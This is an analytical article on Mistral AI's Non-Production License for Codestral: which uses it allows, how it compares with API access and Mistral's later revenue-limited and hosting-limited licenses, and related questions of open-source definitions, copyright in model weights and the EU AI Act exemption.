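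The company trial is the hardest of the six. A company can only evaluate a model through its employees, so if the license banned all internal use by employees, its permission to evaluate would be nearly worthless to businesses. The most sensible reading is that employees can test Codestral but can't do their jobs with it. Having five programmers try it on old, solved bugs should be fine. Having them use it for a month on the company's current product, to see whether they get faster, looks like the employee use that the license bans. The second trial is more informative, but a company that wants to run it should ask Mistral for permission under clause 3.3.

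The developer's autocomplete is the clearest violation. Working as a freelancer wouldn't help much. The reported ban mentions employees, but paid work for a client still isn't one of the four permitted purposes. (The MRL closes this gap by naming contractors as well.)

A private individual who hosts Codestral for free might not be engaged in commercial activity, so the ban on supply might not apply. The service would still have to be for non-production use. A demo for a few friends to test could qualify, but a public site with regular users probably couldn't.

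If the MNPL follows the MRL, anyone who posts a fine-tuned copy must say that they modified the model, and the limits on commercial use still apply. Even an unmodified copy must come with access to the license text. bullerwins posted a converted copy, *Codestral-22B-v0.1-hf*, with an MNPL tag but an empty license file, so users can see which license applies but can't read the terms in that file.

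### The same model through the API

The MNPL applies to the downloaded weights, but businesses could use the same model commercially through Mistral's paid API, as Willison noted at its release. Unlike the MNPL, an earlier version of Mistral AI's *Terms of service* for customers who reach its models through a cloud provider lets them build the models into their own applications and offer them to end users. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* extend the customer's license to its authorized users.

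With paid access, the developer could use autocomplete at work, and the company could run its trial on real projects. Someone who wanted to offer a free service could build it on the API and pay for the tokens. The student and the university could use the API too, but the MNPL already lets them do the same work for free on their own hardware. API customers couldn't post a fine-tuned copy, because they don't receive the weights.

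Mistral AI has retired that API version and directed customers to a later Codestral, but it still lists the old weights under the MNPL. A business that wants to run those weights in production needs a separate license from Mistral under clause 3.3.

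## Was the restriction justified, and what did Mistral do next?

Mistral had a reasonable business motive for restricting Codestral, but the license was much broader than it needed to be. It shut out freelancers and two-person startups along with the companies that were making substantial money from Mistral's free models. Mistral's later licenses exclude fewer people, but the company no longer appears to publish weights for new versions of Codestral.

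### Mistral's case

Mistral AI said on the day of the release that its community and partners were building high-margin products on its models, and that this "sometimes fails to contribute to our success, research, and independence". It therefore planned to keep one family of models under Apache 2.0 and release another under the MNPL, so that anyone building a business on the second would have to pay.

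This is a free-rider argument. Training a model is expensive, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. Under Apache 2.0, a hosting company can download a model, sell access to it and undercut Mistral, because it has no training costs to recover. Mistral also has less money than its biggest competitors. Dotson's *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4* (2026) quotes chief executive Arthur Mensch, who said Mistral had raised roughly $6 billion in three years and other labs had raised hundreds of billions.

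The argument makes sense, but Mistral's post doesn't name any such product or give any figures. That makes it hard to tell how much income the company was losing, or how many of the free riders' customers would otherwise have paid Mistral.

In an article that chatainews (2024) reposted, TechCrunch suggested another motive: Mistral may have trained Codestral partly on copyrighted content. Mistral neither confirmed nor denied this. BigDATAwire repeated the idea and wrote that Mistral had not shared its reasons, which overlooks the post about the license.

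The suggestion is conjecture, and it doesn't explain the license well. TechCrunch's evidence was that Mistral's earlier training data contained copyrighted material, yet Mistral had released models such as Mistral 7B under Apache 2.0. Mistral also sold access to Codestral for commercial use. A ban on commercial use by others wouldn't stop a copyright holder from suing Mistral over the training.

### The objections

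Simon Willison called the license "extremely restrictive", and for working programmers it was. Businesses could test the weights for free and then pay for the API, but that only suited companies willing to send their code to Mistral's servers. A company that wanted the weights so it could keep its code in-house could negotiate a separate license, but a freelancer probably wouldn't bother.

Critics also objected to the word "open". TechCrunch wrote that Mistral's use of it was up for debate, but Willison credited the company with consistently writing "open-weights" instead of "open source". That was fair at the time, but Mistral has since become less careful. Its model card *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* describes a license with an exception for high-revenue companies as an "open-source license".

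Mistral's Non-Production License isn't an open-source license by the usual standard, the Open Source Definition, which the nonprofit Open Source Initiative maintains. The definition forbids licenses that discriminate against fields of endeavor. Standard licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 therefore can't limit a program to certain uses, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains. The definition also forbids discrimination against persons or groups, which rules out a revenue limit.

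For the MNPL, this objection is about labeling. No open-source license could have done what Mistral wanted, so Mistral wrote its own and mostly avoided the term "open source". The standards for what counts as open source are less settled for AI models than for software. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) lists open questions, such as whether publishing the weights is enough and how much a developer must disclose about the training data. But a license that bans production use would not be open source under any of the positions in that debate.

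The most important commercial objection was that programmers could use other models. When Codestral launched, ETCentric named IBM's Granite as the most open code model. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, and its Qwen2.5-Coder later outscored Codestral 25.01 at writing functions. Mistral could reply that Codestral was worth paying for because it was fast and unusually good at completion. That was a decent answer in May 2024, but it became weaker as more good models came out that companies could run for free.

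### What a license can control

A model license can rely on copyright or on contract. If copyright covers the weights, anyone who copies them without permission infringes it, even if they got the file from a third party, whereas a contract binds only the people who agreed to it.

Whether copyright covers model weights is unsettled. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that under US law it may not, because copyright requires a human author and nobody writes the weights. Compiled software, which Mistral's lawyers might cite as a comparison, is also a long string of numbers that no human typed, but it reflects human authorship because a compiler translates it from source code that a programmer wrote. Henderson and Lemley think the link between people and weights is much looser, because developers choose the data and the training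 method but the training process sets the numbers.

If they are right and courts elsewhere agree, Mistral would have to rely on contract. Even if the license counts any use as acceptance, as the MRL does, a court might not hold someone to it who downloaded a copy from a third party and never saw the terms. (The MRL is also under French law, so a US ruling on copyright wouldn't settle the matter.)

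Henderson and Lemley go further and argue that many restrictions of this kind should be unenforceable, because they discourage good-faith research and limit competition. They concede that developers would then have even fewer tools against misuse. That concern has little to do with the MNPL, which protects Mistral's income.

Developers often drop license restrictions when they reuse a model. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licenses across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers dropped restrictive clauses and used a permissive license. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) also found that derived models on Hugging Face tended to have looser licenses than the models they came from. Relabeling doesn't cancel the original terms, but it may keep many users from learning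 of them.

*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises rights holders to back up a restrictive license with contracts or gated access (releasing the files only to approved users). Gating does not affect copies that other people have already posted, and several such copies of Codestral exist. Mistral also cannot recall a copy from someone's computer.

The MNPL probably still deterred large companies, which have lawyers and are reluctant to build a product on a model they have no right to use. It did much less to deter a programmer running Codestral unnoticed on a laptop. Mistral has firm control only over its API, where it can refuse a customer or shut a model down.

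### The European open-source exemption

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that release general-purpose models under a free and open-source license don't have to maintain technical documentation for the authorities or provide information to businesses that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data.

The MNPL doesn't qualify as a free and open-source license under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines exclude licenses that limit use to non-commercial or research purposes, or that require a separate commercial license for specific uses. They also require that the company not monetize the model. Offering it free to academics while charging businesses counts as monetization, so Mistral's arrangement for Codestral would fail on this ground too.

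Licenses with Mistral's later revenue limit almost certainly don't qualify for the exemption either. The Commission counts charging for use above a certain scale as monetization, and it allows few restrictions on use beyond attribution and sharing under comparable terms. Apache 2.0 releases can qualify, but no license exempts a model powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

These guidelines came out more than a year after Codestral, so they can't explain the MNPL. Under them, Mistral now gives up a legal benefit whenever it adds a commercial restriction. The loss is probably small, since a company that sells to banks and governments has to document its models anyway.

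### From Codestral Mamba to Large 4

Mistral began to follow its two-family plan within two months. Eight days after releasing Codestral Mamba under the Apache license, it released the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2 with restrictions. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 2.0* confirms that the company had by then replaced the MNPL with the MRL. Willison noted in *Mistral Large 2* that businesses could use the model through the paid API, the same commercial arrangement as Codestral's.

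Mistral AI apparently released only one model under the MNPL. Of the 24 entries in its *Mistral Models*, a list that runs to May 2025, 20 are under Apache 2.0, three are under the MRL and only the first Codestral is under the MNPL. The list isn't complete, since the company's *Model weights* includes at least two other downloadable models from that period, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24.09.

Mistral did not release the weights for Codestral 25.01, so researchers and hobbyists could not download it as they could the original Codestral under the MNPL. Four months later, Mistral released Devstral Small, a model for coding agents, under Apache 2.0. Companies could run Devstral Small on their own servers for free, but not Mistral's latest completion model.

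Neither Mistral's changelog nor its model overview mentions weights or a license for Codestral 25.08, though the changelog marks Medium 3.5 as open weights. *Codestral (25.08)* (Gupta, 2026) lists the model as an MNPL release that is free for research and testing, which Mistral's documentation doesn't support. The listing probably carried over the license of the first Codestral. Unless Mistral publishes the weights, users should treat 25.08 as a model they can only get from Mistral or its partners.

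In December 2025 Mistral released two large models a week apart under different licenses. Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, came under Apache 2.0, according to heise's *Mistral 3*. It still wasn't fully transparent, as the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records no information about its training data. Devstral 2 came under a modified MIT license that bars companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

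Mistral used both approaches again in 2026. Small 4 is under Apache 2.0, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603*, while Medium 3.5 has a modified MIT license that excludes companies with large revenue. Secondary sources disagree on the threshold, which is $20 million a month in LLM Reference's *Mistral Medium 3.5* and $20 million a year in NVIDIA's *Mistral Medium 3.5*. The monthly figure is more likely, because it matches the modified MIT text that Mistral published in 2025. A company with $100 million in annual revenue would be free to use the model under the monthly threshold but not under the yearly one, so it should check the license file first.

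Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model, on 6 October 2026 without releasing the weights. Three days later, the documentation still listed both the weights and the license as "Coming soon", according to Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). The weights appeared on 29 October, as Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* announced.

Mistral released Large 4 under another new license, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License. According to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026), it allows commercial use, modification and redistribution, with one main exception. A company that sells access to models as a service, directly or through an affiliate, needs a separate license for any commercial use of Large 4. Selling software with Large 4 built into particular features is allowed. The license doesn't define "meaningful control over the inputs", so the boundary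 is unclear for products that let customers write almost any prompt.

| Model | Released | Public weights | License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral 24.05 | May 2024 | Yes | MNPL |
| Codestral Mamba | July 2024 | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Yes | MRL |
| Codestral 25.01 | January 2025 | No | – |
| Devstral Small | May 2025 | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Codestral 25.08 | July 2025 | None listed by Mistral | – |
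| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Devstral 2 | December 2025 | Yes | Modified MIT, revenue limit |
| Mistral Small 4 | March 2026 | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | Yes | Modified MIT, revenue limit |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Yes | Ecosystem license, hosting limit |

### Who is excluded, and who pays

The MNPL depends on what someone does with the model, however small their business. The revenue limit depends on how much their company earns, whatever they do with the model. As a result, the two licenses exclude quite different people:

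| User | MNPL | Modified MIT with revenue limit | Large 4 license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person startup selling an app | Must pay | Free | Free |
| Large bank testing the model | Free | Needs a license | Free |
| Large bank using it for daily work | Must pay | Needs a license | Free |
| Small company selling API access | Must pay | Free | Needs a license |

Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) gives no rights to a company whose revenue exceeded $20 million in the preceding month, or about $240 million a year for a company with steady sales. A bank above that limit can't even test the weights without asking Mistral. A retailer that earns $15 million in most months and $25 million in December would lose its rights in January and regain them in February.

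The clause also counts an employer's revenue. Read literally, it stops a programmer who works at a bank from using Devstral 2 for a hobby project at home. It may also exclude researchers at a large university, whom the MNPL permitted to use the models it covered. Mistral probably didn't intend either result, but the text has no exception for personal use or research.

The same limit applies to modified versions, whoever makes them. A startup can fine-tune Devstral 2 and sell a service that runs on its own servers. If the startup instead installs the model on a large bank's servers, the bank needs a license from Mistral, which can refuse. The bank could also pay to use the model on Mistral's hosted services.

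The revenue limit fits Mistral's 2024 complaint better than the MNPL did, because it exempts small developers and charges companies with high revenue. It should also be easier to enforce, since a company's revenue is often public, while Mistral is unlikely to find out what a programmer does with Codestral on a laptop. But the limit still lets a small hosting company sell Devstral 2 in direct competition with Mistral.

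The Large 4 license closes that gap, and hosting companies are easy to spot because they have to advertise. Most other companies can use the weights for free if they can afford the hardware. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that even the compressed version needs four data-center GPUs. Many companies will instead rent access from Mistral or a host it has licensed.

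Mistral also hosts another company's model, having offered Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.3 through its API since September 2026. If it does this without paying Z.ai, it is profiting from another company's free model, the practice it complained about in 2024.
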